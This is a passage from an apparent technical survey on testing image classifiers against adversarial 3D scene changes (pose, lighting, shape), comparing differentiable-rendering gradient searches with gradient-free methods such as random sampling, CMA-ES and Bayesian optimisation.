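| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The row without a time limit matters most here because it shows whether the picture still contains enough information to determine the label. These images nearly always did, so most of the classifiers' errors were real failures. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that handles both images and text, did almost as well as people, but the researchers can't rule out that its training data included the 3D models, which were available online.

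The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the classifiers, since nearly half of the rotated images were chosen because EfficientNet had misclassified them. On the other rotated images, the five classifiers averaged 80.0%, and people were still almost perfect. Choosing between only two options may also have helped people. Someone who can't make out a stretcher may well pick it when the only alternative is a matchstick, so people could probably have named fewer than 98.9% of the images unaided.

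The rotations were also random, whereas a worst-case search selects the views with the highest loss, which are likely to include some that nobody can recognize. Many of the images that people failed to identify at 40 milliseconds showed objects, such as a corkscrew, a violin and a crib, with the long axis pointing at the viewer. With more time, people could usually name these too. An end-on view is therefore a sign that the object may be unrecognizable, but excluding all such views would discard some legitimate failures.

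Lighting affects which viewing angles leave the right answer unchanged. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) covered 3D models with the texture of some other object and asked 131 students to identify the shape from ten categories. From typical viewpoints, the students were right 95% of the time, with or without shading. From atypical viewpoints, such as from behind, they were right 94% of the time with shading but only 85% without it, when they saw just the outline filled with texture. A limit on angle that works when the object is lit from the side may therefore be too loose when it is lit from behind.

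People are not a perfect reference in harder tasks. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) asked more than 300 people to find the object that didn't match the others across different views. They scored 78.9% on a normalised scale. A model trained on many views of each scene scored 83.0%, not significantly different from people, while a model trained on single images scored 28.5%. In the scene-matching task of *4MT-VLM* (2026), a human observer was right in 82% of trials with a changed viewpoint. Qwen3-VL-235B, a model for images and text, was right in 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Neither task involves naming an object, but both show that a tester may have to decide how many people must agree before a label counts as preserved, as Jacobsen and colleagues did with their 70% threshold.

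People have fewer images to judge if they check only those that a search returns. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, altered the internal values of an image-generating network until a classifier gave a chosen wrong label. A labeller who didn't know the purpose of the study then decided whether each image still showed the original class, showed something else, was unclear or showed nothing meaningful. One image of a Komodo dragon, altered until the classifier labelled it "overskirt", no longer looked like a dragon to the labeller, so the researchers left it out of the results. This check removes false failures, but it can't recover real failures that the search might have found had it not stopped at an invalid image.

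### What is a small change to a scene?

Five degrees, ten centimetres and a 20% change in brightness have no common scale, as Jain and colleagues noted, and this has practical consequences. Suppose a classifier recognises a chair in its starting position and only two changes make it fail. Failure A is a turn of 15 degrees, and failure B is a camera shift of 20 centimetres. Which failure is nearer depends on the units:

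| Units | Size of A | Size of B | Nearer failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| degrees and centimetres | 15 | 20 | A |
| degrees and metres | 15 | 0.20 | B |
| radians and centimetres | 0.26 | 20 | A |
| radians and metres | 0.26 | 0.20 | B |

The scene and the classifier are the same in every row. A tester who works in degrees and centimetres and allows changes up to size 17 will find A and miss B. Another who works in radians and metres and allows changes up to 0.25 will find B and miss A. The choice of units affects any norm ball in scene space in this way, including the parametric norm balls that Liu and colleagues use for lighting and shape.

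Dividing each parameter by its allowed range replaces an arbitrary choice of units with a choice of ranges, which is at least easier to discuss. With limits of 30 degrees and 50 centimetres, A has size 0.5 and B has size 0.4, so B is nearer. If the tester widens the first limit to 60 degrees, A's size falls to 0.25 and A becomes nearer. Dunn and colleagues divided each internal value of their generator by its standard deviation (its usual spread), but changes of equal size could still look very unequal to people.

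Another option is to set a separate limit for each parameter, say 30 degrees of rotation and 50 centimetres of movement either way, instead of using a single measure of size. The allowed scenes, and therefore the worst case, are then the same in any units. But these limits also allow every extreme at once, such as the largest turn at the greatest distance in the dimmest light, and people may fail on those scenes even if they cope with each extreme on its own. Separate limits also provide no way to tell which failure is nearest to the original scene.

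Human performance could perhaps provide a common unit for different kinds of change. In *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation*, 89 people sorted briefly shown objects that varied in position, size, rotation in the image plane and rotation in depth, and people and networks largely agreed on which kinds of variation were harder. One could therefore define a unit as the change that lowers human accuracy by, say, one percentage point. However, the amount of rotation in one unit, for example, would differ between objects. Turning a plain ball has no effect on accuracy, while turning a painting by 90 degrees can make it unrecognizable.

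### Three aims and their perturbation sets

Requiring the right label to stay the same rules out some changes, but which of the others to test depends on the test's purpose. For example, people can still label a picture of an overturned chair at dusk, but not every test needs to include one.

If the aim is to resist an attacker, the perturbation set should contain every change the attacker can make, large or small. An attacker who uploads image files can set every pixel, while one who puts objects in front of a fixed camera can tip over a chair or wait for dusk but can't move the camera or edit its output. Dunn and colleagues say their method is not meant as an attack, because it is unclear how an attacker could present the altered images without write access to the classifier's input.

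A tester who wants to cover the conditions met in use would set the limits from records of the place where the classifier will work, such as how high the camera hangs, how dark it gets and whether chairs fall over. The camera roll of up to 30 degrees in the previous section's aircraft study is a limit of this kind. The allowed changes may have to include accidental views, since a moving camera will capture some. The right response to those is "can't tell", so the test must be able to score that answer as correct.

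The third aim is to find failures within the training distribution, the range of images the classifier learned from. CMA-Search, a gradient-free method, does this by keeping its scene parameters within the training ranges, so an unfamiliar view can't explain the failures it finds. The overturned chair belongs in this set only if the training images included chairs like it. Developers can easily check this if they rendered the training images themselves, but photographs collected from the web usually have no record of the camera angle. Michalkiewicz and colleagues describe a model that mistook a mattress for a closed laptop, which they attribute to training data with far more laptops than mattresses seen from that angle. This failure matters for a furniture warehouse, but a test restricted to the training distribution might never include it.

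## How does the search work when gradients can pass through the renderer?

After choosing which scenes to allow, a tester still has to find the worst one. *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020) defines a differentiable renderer as one that makes an image from a scene and can also carry gradients from the image back to the scene. With such a renderer, the tester can search much as in a pixel attack, using projected gradient descent to change the scene parameters instead of the pixels.

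### From the pixels back to the scene

By the chain rule, as in the second section, the gradient with respect to the scene parameters is Jᵀ∇ₓL, the pixel gradient combined with the derivatives of the pixels. The search repeats

zᵗ⁺¹ = Π( zᵗ + α · Jᵀ∇ₓL )

where α is again the step size and Π the projection back into the perturbation set.

For example, suppose an image has only three pixel values, and turning up a lamp by one unit raises them by 0.5, 0.2 and 0. If the loss has derivatives of 2, −1 and 4 with respect to these values, its derivative with respect to the lamp is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 + 4 × 0 = 0.8. Turning up the lamp by 0.1 should raise the loss by about 0.08. The loss is most sensitive to the third pixel value, which the lamp can't change.

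For a mesh with 10,000 corners, backpropagation computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to all 30,000 corner coordinates in one backward pass through the classifier and then the renderer. Estimating them by nudging one coordinate at a time would take at least 30,000 extra renderings. Backpropagation also avoids writing out the full Jacobian J, which would have about 4.5 billion entries for a 224 by 224 colour image.

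Choosing α is harder than in a pixel attack because scene parameters have different units. Suppose one search measures rotation in radians and another in degrees. The derivative per degree is 57.3 times smaller than the derivative per radian, and a degree is also 57.3 times smaller than a radian, so with the same α, the search in radians turns the object about 3,300 times as far. If the search uses only the sign of each derivative, the difference falls to a factor of 57.3.

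To change an object's shape, Liu and colleagues pass the gradient from the pixel colours to the normal of each triangle (the direction it faces), and then to the positions of the corners. To fool a classifier from several cameras at once, they add up the gradients from all the views before each step.

### One pixel on the edge of an object

*Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) divides mesh rendering into two stages. The first computes where each corner of the mesh falls on the screen, which varies smoothly with the object's shape and pose. The second, rasterisation, finds the triangle that covers the centre of each pixel and gives the pixel that triangle's colour. Gradients can't pass through this second stage, because a triangle either covers the centre or doesn't.

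A single pixel is enough to show the problem. Let it stretch from 0 to 1 along a line, with a white object covering everything to the left of position e and a black background. One renderer samples the pixel only at its centre, 0.5, and another averages over its whole width:

| Edge position e | Brightness with point sampling | Brightness with area averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
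| 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |

With point sampling, the pixel's brightness jumps from 0 to 1 as the object's edge, at position e, crosses the pixel's centre. The derivative of brightness with respect to e doesn't exist at the jump and is zero everywhere else. A gradient search that starts at e = 0.3 therefore leaves the object where it is, although a move of just over 0.2 would turn the pixel white. With area averaging, the brightness equals the share of the pixel that the object covers, so the derivative is 1.

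Many renderers approximate the area average by sampling many points per pixel, which gives an accurate image but not an accurate derivative. With e = 0.3 and 1,000 random points, about 300 land on the object, and the average brightness is close to 0.3. But each point is either black or white and stays that way when the edge moves very slightly, so the derivative at each point is zero, and so is the average. Differentiating the renderer's code line by line therefore gives 0 when the correct answer is 1. Li (2019), in *Differentiable Visual Computing*, explains that the derivative of a jump is a spike of zero width, which random points have no chance of hitting.

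Inside a triangle the colour varies smoothly, so derivatives with respect to texture or lamp brightness need no special treatment. The problem affects parameters that move an outline or the edge of a shadow, such as shape, pose and lamp position.

### Four remedies and their costs

Kato and colleagues keep the ordinary image and replace only the derivative. They divide the change in the pixel's colour if the edge reached its centre by the distance the edge would have to move to get there. In the example with e = 0.3, the colour change is 1 and the distance is 0.2, so the derivative is 5. A pixel whose centre is ten pixels from the edge gets a derivative of 0.1, even though a tiny movement of the edge would not affect it. The method sets the derivative to zero if the colour change would not help the search.

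These approximate derivatives usually have the wrong size, and sometimes they are non-zero where nothing should change. *Differentiable Rendering* (2020), a survey, notes that OpenDR, an earlier approximate renderer, aims for useful gradients rather than accurate ones. Li tested OpenDR and Kato and colleagues' renderer on a plane that slides sideways under a fixed lamp. The bright spot stays still, so only the pixels at the plane's border should change. Both renderers also gave non-zero derivatives around the bright spot, because they estimate derivatives from colour differences between pixels. *Soft Rasterizer* (2019) points out that neither renderer sends gradients to hidden triangles or to a triangle's depth. Its own method does both by smoothly blending the contributions of all triangles. However, this smoothing lets colours leak across outlines, which is why Kato and colleagues kept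 the hard edges in their images. Approximate gradients have also done poorly in searches over poses.

Liu and colleagues leave changes of visibility out of the derivative. They argue that an infinitesimal movement doesn't change which surface a pixel shows. In the one-pixel example, this gives a derivative of 0, which is right for point sampling away from the jump but wrong for area averaging. They differentiate only the effect of light and surface direction on shading, and derive exact formulas for it by assuming matte surfaces, distant lights and no light bouncing between objects. An attack usually takes fewer than ten steps and a few seconds. The method can handle more than 100,000 variables, while OpenDR ran out of memory above 3,500. But it can't search over poses, which they leave to future work.

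Edge sampling, the method in Li's thesis, adds the missing part of the derivative:

change in a pixel = change in colour within surfaces + (colour on one side of the edge − colour on the other) × distance the edge moves

In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 per unit of movement, which is correct. For a light grey object (0.8) on a dark grey background (0.3), the second term would be 0.5. To estimate the second term, the renderer picks random points on the visible outlines and traces two light paths from each, one just to either side of the edge. It handles shadows the same way, but uses the outline as seen from the surface that the light falls on.

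Li checked these gradients by moving objects slightly and rendering again, and the two methods agreed to within 1%. Moving the objects usually took a hundred to a thousand times as many samples to reach that accuracy. However, computing gradients with edge sampling still takes roughly 10 to 20 times as long as rendering the image alone. The method also assumes that triangles don't cut through one another and that no surface is a perfect mirror.

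One can also train a neural network to imitate a renderer and differentiate the network instead. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* does this with a network that takes surface normals, lighting and material as input. The derivatives are only as accurate as the network's imitation of the renderer, and Liu and colleagues argue that the network is biased towards the style of the renderings it was trained on. They also say that each attack takes 12 minutes on average. The camera must stay fixed, and the network can't rotate or move objects.

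### Searching over light

Liu and colleagues describe the light around an object as a sum of 49 spherical harmonics, smooth patterns that play the same part on a sphere as sine waves do on a line. Each pattern has one weight for each of the three colours, making 147 numbers in all. Because these patterns are all fairly smooth, the search can't create the sharp, speckled lighting that would resemble pixel noise. The search started from measured real-world lighting, in scenes that ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet classifier, labelled correctly. With new lighting, the classifier labelled a T-shirt as a miniskirt and a street sign as a water tower. Searches restricted to daylight, with three parameters for the sky, also found failures, but with more difficulty.

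Another experiment compared changes designed to fool the classifier with random ones inside two parametric norm balls, one for light and one for shape. Each lighting coefficient could change by at most 0.1, and each surface point could move by at most 0.002 along each axis. Among 10,000 altered lights and 10,000 altered shapes, the designed changes fooled the classifier more often than the random ones.

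To see whether the failures were peculiar to ResNet, the researchers showed 5,000 of these images to other networks, which gave wrong labels at these rates:

| What the search changed | AlexNet | SqueezeNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 81.2% | 78.6% | 65.0% | 43.5% |
| Shape | 70.3% | 71.1% | 58.9% | 40.1% |

The attack may not have caused all of these errors, because AlexNet and SqueezeNet are weaker networks and might have mislabelled some of the unaltered renderings too.

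The effects of changing the lighting and changing the shape differed far more when the camera moved. The researchers took 500 correctly classified views of an object, ran the search on a few of them and tested the result on the rest. Lighting designed for one view caused errors in 29.4% of the unseen views, and lighting designed for five views caused errors in 64.2%. For shape changes, the figures were 0.6% and 3.6%.

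Liu and colleagues also tested whether training on such images helps with real photographs. They trained small networks on CIFAR-100 alone, on CIFAR-100 plus 100 images with random lighting, and on CIFAR-100 plus 100 images with lighting from the gradient search. All three kinds reached about 77% on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test. The researchers then took 500 photographs of oranges in a laboratory while a projector cast different light patterns on them. Averaged over five networks of each kind, accuracy on these photographs was 4.6% with CIFAR-100 alone, 40.4% with random lighting added and 65.8% with lighting from the search added. Random lighting thus accounts for 35.8 of the 61.2 points gained, and the search for the other 25.4. This is a large gain from 100 images, but all the photographs showed one kind of object under one projector.

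### A scene search held to small pixel changes

*Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* limited how much the picture could change. The researchers trained two classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-34, on renderings of objects in 55 categories, and picked 233 images that both labelled correctly with ResNet-34 especially confident. They then ran up to 120 steps of an iterated fast gradient sign method, and cut off any pixel change above 18 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table gives the attack success rate and, in brackets, the root-mean-square colour change per pixel in thousandths of the full range:

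| What the search changed | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.00% (5.7) | 99.57% (5.1) |
| Surface normals | 89.27% (10.8) | 88.41% (9.3) |
| Lighting | 29.61% (25.8) | 14.16% (29.3) |
| Material | 18.88% (25.8) | 3.43% (55.2) |
| Normals, lighting and material | 94.42% (18.1) | 94.85% (16.4) |

Changing the normals worked almost as well as changing the pixels because the search could choose a separate surface direction for each point of the image, and each direction affects only a small spot in the picture. Changing the lighting or material alters many pixels at once. The low success rates for lighting and material don't show that lighting is harmless, because the researchers used small steps to keep changes below the cutoff. In the attacks on ResNet-34, the cutoff applied to an average of 6.3 pixels or fewer out of about 200,000. So the searches may have run out of steps,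 and the researchers expected a more powerful optimiser to find more failures. A similar experiment on a program that answers questions about pictures gave the same order, with success rates of 96.33% for pixels, 83.67% for normals, 48.67% for lighting and 8.33% for material.

As the second section mentioned, this paper found that most pixel attacks fail after re-rendering. To test this, the researchers searched for normals, lighting and material whose rendering would match the attacked image, using three step sizes and two optimisers. In the attacks on AlexNet, the wrong label survived in only 8 cases, and the researchers suggest that re-rendering could serve as a defence. But the search barely reduced the difference from the attacked image, so the final rendering may have been little different from the original one. The researchers also acknowledge that either the renderer can't produce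 an image like the attacked one, or the search couldn't find a scene that would.

### Searching over shape

*MeshAdv* moves the corners of a mesh, using a version of Kato and colleagues' renderer. The researchers chose objects of a single colour from seven classes, including aeroplanes, chairs and bottles, and rendered each class with 72 combinations of camera and lighting. Two ImageNet classifiers, DenseNet and Inception-v3, labelled all the unaltered renderings correctly. For each rendering, the search tried to produce each of the six other labels in turn. It minimised

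loss for the chosen wrong label + λ × roughness

where roughness is the sum of squared differences between the movements of neighbouring corners, and λ sets how much smoothness counts. Even for the hardest target label, at least 98.6% of attempts succeeded, and searches over surface colour did equally well.

To check the altered objects, 49 people made 3,820 judgements. Each time, they saw an object for two seconds and chose between its true class and the attack's target class. They picked the true class 99.29% of the time. The task was easy because there were only two options, but the result shows that the changed shapes didn't look like their target classes.

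Success depended strongly on the viewpoint. The researchers optimised one shape over several camera angles and tested it on 20 others from the same range, counting only errors that gave the chosen wrong label:

| Views used in the search | Angles from 45° to 60° | Angles from 35° to 70° | Angles from 15° to 75° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

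The attack's success also depended on the renderer. When the researchers rendered the altered shapes with Mitsuba, a slower and more realistic program, using the same camera and light settings, about 60% still caused an error, but few produced the intended label. Searching through a simplified renderer evidently finds some failures that are specific to that renderer.

A critic could object that these shape changes are really texture changes, because moving a corner even a little tilts the triangles around it and makes them lighter or darker, while the object's outline barely moves. Suppose a ball one unit wide fills the height of a 224-pixel image and has 10,000 corners, so that its triangles have sides of about 0.019. Moving one corner outwards by 0.002 tilts an adjoining triangle by about 7 degrees, and Liu and colleagues allow that much movement along each axis. If the surface is white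 and matte and the light strikes it at 45 degrees, the triangle's brightness changes by 20 to 23 on the 0 to 255 scale, while the outline shifts by less than half a pixel.

*MeshAdv* supports the objection. It reports the largest movements in strongly curved regions near the camera and explains them by their effect on normals and shading. In Liu and colleagues' method, the gradient accounts only for shading, because the method ignores changes of visibility. Liu and colleagues' criticism of texture attacks, that painting independent dots amounts to choosing pixels, therefore applies partly to their shape attacks too. The shape attacks are more constrained because adjoining triangles share corners and can't tilt independently, and because shading can change a surface's brightness but can't paint arbitrary colours. *MeshAdv* restricts the changes further by penalising roughness.

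### Searching over pose and everything else

With edge sampling, a search can also change the pose of an object or camera. Li demonstrated this on one rendered scene with a stop sign, which the VGG-16 network initially labeled a street sign. The search varied 2,256 parameters, including the camera's pose, the sun's position, and the sign's position, rotation and shape. After 5 steps the network's top label was "handrail", and after 23 steps the combined probability of "street sign" and "traffic light" was below 5%. Li doesn't present this as a reliable attack, because rendered scenes have different statistics from photographs.

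Jain and colleagues used Li's renderer for a larger test on 12 classes of objects. Their three converted pixel attacks mainly rotated the objects and lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 98.6% to 48.5%, 52.9% and 65.7%. The drop varied widely by class. Accuracy on buses fell from 96.9% to zero under all three attacks, while accuracy on aeroplanes never fell below 83.6%. Thirty people who looked at samples of the altered images named the object correctly 98% of the time, so most of these errors were real failures of the classifier.

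Searches without gradients sometimes reduced accuracy more than gradient-based searches did. Trying evenly spread rotations of up to 43 degrees either way reduced accuracy to 27.4%, although it needed about five times as many trials to find each useful failure. With rotations of up to 17 degrees, the same method only reduced accuracy to 75.7%. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of gradients, because the methods searched different ranges of rotations.

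### Gaussian splatting and other recent renderers

*RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 28 works on adversarial attacks and differentiable rendering. Fifteen changed textures, seven geometry, five poses, two lighting and one the camera or other sensor, with some works counted in more than one group. The survey also found that researchers had barely begun to use the newer scene models, which can be built from photographs of a real place.

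The most popular of these models, 3D Gaussian splatting, replaces triangles with soft, semi-transparent blobs. According to *Characterizing Detectability in 3DGS Poisoning* (2026), each blob has a centre, an opacity, a covariance matrix that sets its size and stretch, and coefficients that let its colour vary with the viewing direction. The renderer projects the blobs onto the screen and blends them. *Computer vision training dataset generation for robotic environments using Gaussian splatting* (2025) describes how training compares the rendered images with photographs and uses gradients to adjust every blob. An attack can compute gradients through the renderer in the same way, using the classifier's loss instead of the difference from a photograph.

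Soft blobs largely avoid the edge problem. A blob's contribution to a pixel falls off as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the on-screen distance between the blob's centre and the pixel's centre, and σ is the blob's width. A white, fully opaque blob with σ = 1 pixel, centred one pixel away, gives a brightness of 0.61. Moving it 0.1 pixels closer raises this to 0.67, whereas moving the point-sampled edge would not change the brightness until the edge crossed the pixel's centre. Neural radiance fields, an earlier type of scene model, also provide derivatives, but computing them takes a lot of memory.

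*3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) applies projected gradient descent directly to the blobs of a scene to attack object detectors such as Faster R-CNN. It also uses the blobs' direction-dependent colours to make a scene that misleads a detector only from certain viewpoints. A search that can recolour every blob is close to a texture attack, and if the colours can also depend on the view, it comes closer still to a pixel attack. Moving the camera, or moving all of an object's blobs together, would more clearly change the underlying form.

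*Meshtryoshka* (2026) renders meshes by surrounding each surface with several closely spaced, semi-transparent shells. An ordinary rasteriser finds where each line of sight crosses the shells, and a formula blends their colours according to their distance from the surface. Moving the surface changes the blend gradually, so gradients can pass through the blending step even though the rasteriser provides none.

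However, realistic pictures don't guarantee a reliable test. *AdvScene* (2026) studies adversarial patches, which are patterns placed in a scene to mislead a classifier or detector. It warns that standard Gaussian splatting may not preserve the fine detail that makes a patch work. If a patch fails in such a scene, the classifier may be robust to it, or the renderer may have blurred the pattern.

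## How does the search work without gradients?

Many renderers, including Blender (a free 3D graphics program) and Unreal Engine (used in many video games), return only the finished picture, without derivatives. The owner of a commercial classifier may likewise reveal only its outputs. A tester can still treat the renderer and classifier together as a black box that turns scene parameters into a loss. This can make sense even when gradients are available. For example, the ordinary renderer that Alcorn and colleagues used was several orders of magnitude faster than their differentiable one.

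The most computation in a gradient-free search goes to classifier calls, each of which requires rendering one candidate and running the classifier on the picture. *Feature-Guided Diffusion for Non-Differentiable Inverse Rendering* (2026) divides gradient-free methods into two families. Search-based methods try points at random without assuming that neighbouring points behave alike, while evolution-based methods move a population of candidates through the space together. Other methods use the classifier's outputs to estimate a gradient or build a model of the loss.

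### Random sampling and grids

The simplest search draws every scene parameter at random from its allowed range, renders the scene, records the loss and repeats. The tester keeps the worst candidate. If a share p of the allowed scenes causes an error, the chance that N draws include at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each random draw has a probability p = 1% of producing an error, 300 draws find at least one error about 95% of the time. The number of parameters doesn't directly change this calculation, but it can affect p. Suppose the classifier fails only when every parameter lies in one particular tenth of its range. With one parameter, p is 1 in 10; with three, it is 1 in 1,000; and with nine, it is 1 in a billion.

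Random sampling is hard to beat when errors are common. In Alcorn and colleagues' study, the classifier was right on only 3.09% of random poses for the median object, so almost any draw produced an error. Some of the objects were more than three times as far away as in the views the researchers used to check their 3D models. Finding a pose that gives one chosen wrong label is harder. For that, the researchers drew ten random poses at each of 30 evenly spaced depths, for a total of 300 classifier calls, because distance strongly affected the classifier's answers.

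A grid search tries every combination of a few values per parameter. With k values for each of d parameters it needs k^d calls, which was feasible for the three parameters Engstrom and colleagues searched. In *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent*, Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter ran a grid with four values for each of seven parameters, which took 16,384 calls per scene. The same grid over 17 parameters would have needed 17 billion calls, so they left it out. A grid covers the whole range evenly, but it can miss any failure narrower than its spacing.

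### Finite differences

A tester can also estimate the gradient by nudging one parameter at a time:

∂L/∂zᵢ ≈ [ L(zᵢ + h/2) − L(zᵢ − h/2) ] / h

To estimate the derivative for each parameter, the tester makes two calls, one with the parameter raised by a small number h and one with it lowered by h, while all other parameters stay fixed. After estimating every derivative, the tester takes a gradient step and starts again.

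Alcorn and colleagues described an object's pose with nine parameters. Three give its position, and the other six are the sine and cosine of three rotation angles, which avoid the jump in value between 360 and 0 degrees. Each step of the search took 18 renderings, two per parameter. The search started from the best of the 300 random poses and ran for 100 steps, so it used about 2,100 renderings in total.

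Finite differences partly avoid the previous section's problem of zero derivatives at sharp edges, because the step h moves the object enough to change some pixels. With h = 0.001 radians, turning an object in the image plane moves a point 100 pixels from the centre of rotation by 0.1 pixels. The outline there crosses the centres of up to about one in ten of the pixels along it, and those pixels change colour. The estimate is coarse because it depends on which pixels change, but it includes the effect of moving the outline.

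### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy keeps a centre μ and a cloud of possible scenes around it:

1. Draw a number of candidates from a normal distribution centred on μ.
2. Render them all and rank them by loss.
3. Move μ to a weighted average of the worst-classified candidates.
4. Repeat from the new centre.

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, also adjusts the shape of the cloud. The covariance matrix records how widely the candidates spread along each parameter and which parameters vary together. If a classifier fails mostly when the camera is low and the lamp is dim, the high-loss candidates will tend to have both properties, and the update stretches the cloud in that direction. The standard version uses only the ranking of the candidates, so it behaves the same whether the tester measures the loss or its logarithm. Its usual population for d parameters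 is 4 + 3 ln d, rounded down, which gives 10 candidates per generation when d is nine or ten.

In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) used CMA-ES for the opposite purpose, to find scenes that classifiers got right. They wanted to check that each of their 2,618 3D models, from 560 ImageNet classes, could be recognised from at least one viewpoint. The search varied nine parameters for the camera, the light and the background colour in Blender. For a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, it typically needed seven generations. All three classifiers failed on five of the 3D models, mostly long objects such as a bullet train, until the researchers let the camera come closer. A gradient-free search covers only the parameter ranges it is given, so the badly chosen camera range had made these 3D models look faulty.

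### A gradient from random samples

Natural evolution strategies estimate a gradient from random samples. Instead of the loss at one scene, they consider the average loss over a normal cloud with centre μ and width σ. The gradient of this average is

∇_μ average of L(μ + σε) = average of [ L(μ + σε) · ε / σ ]

where ε is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. This works because μ affects only how likely each scene is, and the loss of any given scene stays fixed. Differentiating the average therefore means differentiating the probability density. The derivative of its logarithm, which statisticians call the score, is ε/σ. Nobody has to differentiate the loss, the renderer or the classifier.

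The tester draws n random directions and measures the loss after a step along each one and after a step the opposite way. The gradient estimate is the average of each direction, ε, multiplied by its difference in loss. Each estimate takes 2n calls, and the tester chooses n. The word "natural" refers to a rescaling that changes only the step size when the cloud has a fixed width. ViewFool, a search for misleading viewpoints on objects rendered with neural radiance fields, estimates its gradients this way.

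In the one-pixel example from the previous section, the object's edge was at 0.3, and point sampling gave a derivative of zero because the pixel turns white only at 0.5. With a cloud of samples of width σ = 0.2, about 16% land beyond 0.5, so the average brightness is 0.16 and its derivative is about 1.2. The search now has a direction to follow, but it follows the slope of the averaged loss, and averaging over a wide cloud can hide a narrow failure entirely.

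### Bayesian optimisation and learned policies

Bayesian optimisation uses all earlier results to choose each new candidate. It usually fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the loss at any untried scene and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The tester then picks the scene that ranks highest under a scoring rule, renders it, adds the result to the data and refits the model. One common rule, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted loss. Suppose scene A has a predicted loss of 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and scene B has 0.40 with an uncertainty of 0.20. With a multiple of two, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.80, so the search tries B.

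Each step takes one call, which suits slow renderers. But the calculations between calls become the bottleneck as results accumulate, because the computation for an exact fit grows with the cube of the number of results. Going from 500 results to 5,000 means each refit takes about 1,000 times as much computation.

A tester can also use reinforcement learning to train a policy, a program that proposes scenes. The policy assigns a probability to every scene. After each batch of trials, training raises the probability of high-loss scenes, using the same score formula as natural evolution strategies. The policy can represent complicated combinations of parameters, but it needs many calls before it learns anything.

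### Why pixel attacks need more calls

These calculations compare the nine pose parameters with the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image:

| Method | Nine scene parameters | 150,528 pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, two values per parameter | 512 calls | 2^150,528 calls |
| Finite differences | 18 calls per step | 301,056 calls per step |
| Score-function gradient, 50 pairs of samples | 100 calls, about 23° off the true direction | 100 calls, about 89° off |
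| CMA-ES, usual population | 10 calls per generation, 45 numbers in the covariance matrix | 39 calls per generation, 11 billion numbers |

The angles are calculated by treating the loss as close to linear within the cloud of samples. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is then about √(n/(n + d)) for n pairs of samples and d parameters. An estimate that is 89 degrees off is almost as bad as a random direction. Each step along it still raises the loss, but only slightly, so the attacker has to take many steps.

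Black-box attackers therefore avoid treating all pixels separately. Square Attack, one of the four methods in AutoAttack, recolours square blocks of pixels at random and keeps a change if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 calls to the classifier per image, far fewer than a single step of finite differences would need.

### The adversarial examiner

Shu and colleagues call their test an adversarial examiner and compare it to a job interview, where each question depends on the answers so far, while a fixed test set is more like a standardised exam. For each object, the examiner proposes viewing conditions, receives the classifier's loss on the rendered image and uses that loss to choose the next proposal, repeating this for T steps. The researchers built two examiners, one using Bayesian optimisation with the upper confidence bound and the other a policy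 trained by reinforcement learning.

The policy is an LSTM, a type of neural network that produces a sequence. Each parameter's range is divided into 100 values. The network chooses the lamp's power first, then chooses each remaining parameter based on the earlier choices. With nine parameters, there are 10¹⁸ possible scenes.

They tested two classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet34, on ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models with 51,190 objects in 55 classes. They trained both on ten random renderings per object, made in Blender. Twelve parameters described the viewing conditions. The examiners left the direction of the sun at a random fixed setting and searched the other nine: the sun's strength, the power and position of a lamp, and the camera's position and roll. For each class, the test used the validation object that the classifier recognised most confidently. The table gives the average probability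 of the right class:

| Classifier | Examiner | Start | T = 100 | T = 300 | T = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Learned policy | 63.98% | 65.91% | 18.92% | 2.27% |
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimisation | 60.05% | 43.58% | 29.98% | 25.43% |
| ResNet34 | Learned policy | 69.03% | 68.58% | 38.86% | 13.13% |
| ResNet34 | Bayesian optimisation | 64.19% | 54.89% | 48.07% | 45.55% |

The Bayesian examiner found weaknesses sooner, but the policy eventually found scenes that were much worse for the classifiers. However, the columns don't compare equal numbers of calls. The policy learned from batches of 32 scenes, so if each step is one batch, 500 steps took 16,000 calls per object, against about 500 for Bayesian optimisation. After 3,200 calls, the policy had hardly lowered the score.

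The scoring also puts the Bayesian examiner at a disadvantage. The procedure, as Shu and colleagues write it, returns the loss on the last scene tried, which need not be the highest loss found. A trained policy keeps proposing similar scenes with high loss, so its last proposal usually has a high loss too. Bayesian optimisation keeps trying scenes where its estimate of the loss is uncertain, so its last scene may be easy for the classifier. Reporting the highest loss found would match the maximum in their own formula.

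In a further experiment, the researchers deliberately created a weakness to test whether the examiner would find it. They trained a ResNet34 only on views between 30 degrees below and 30 degrees above the horizontal, then let the examiner search all elevations. Of 200 images of a can, half came from random sampling and half from the examiner. The misclassified images formed two large groups, one seen from above and one from below. This is good evidence that the method can find a large weakness, though random sampling would probably have found this one too, since two-thirds of the allowed elevations were missing from training.

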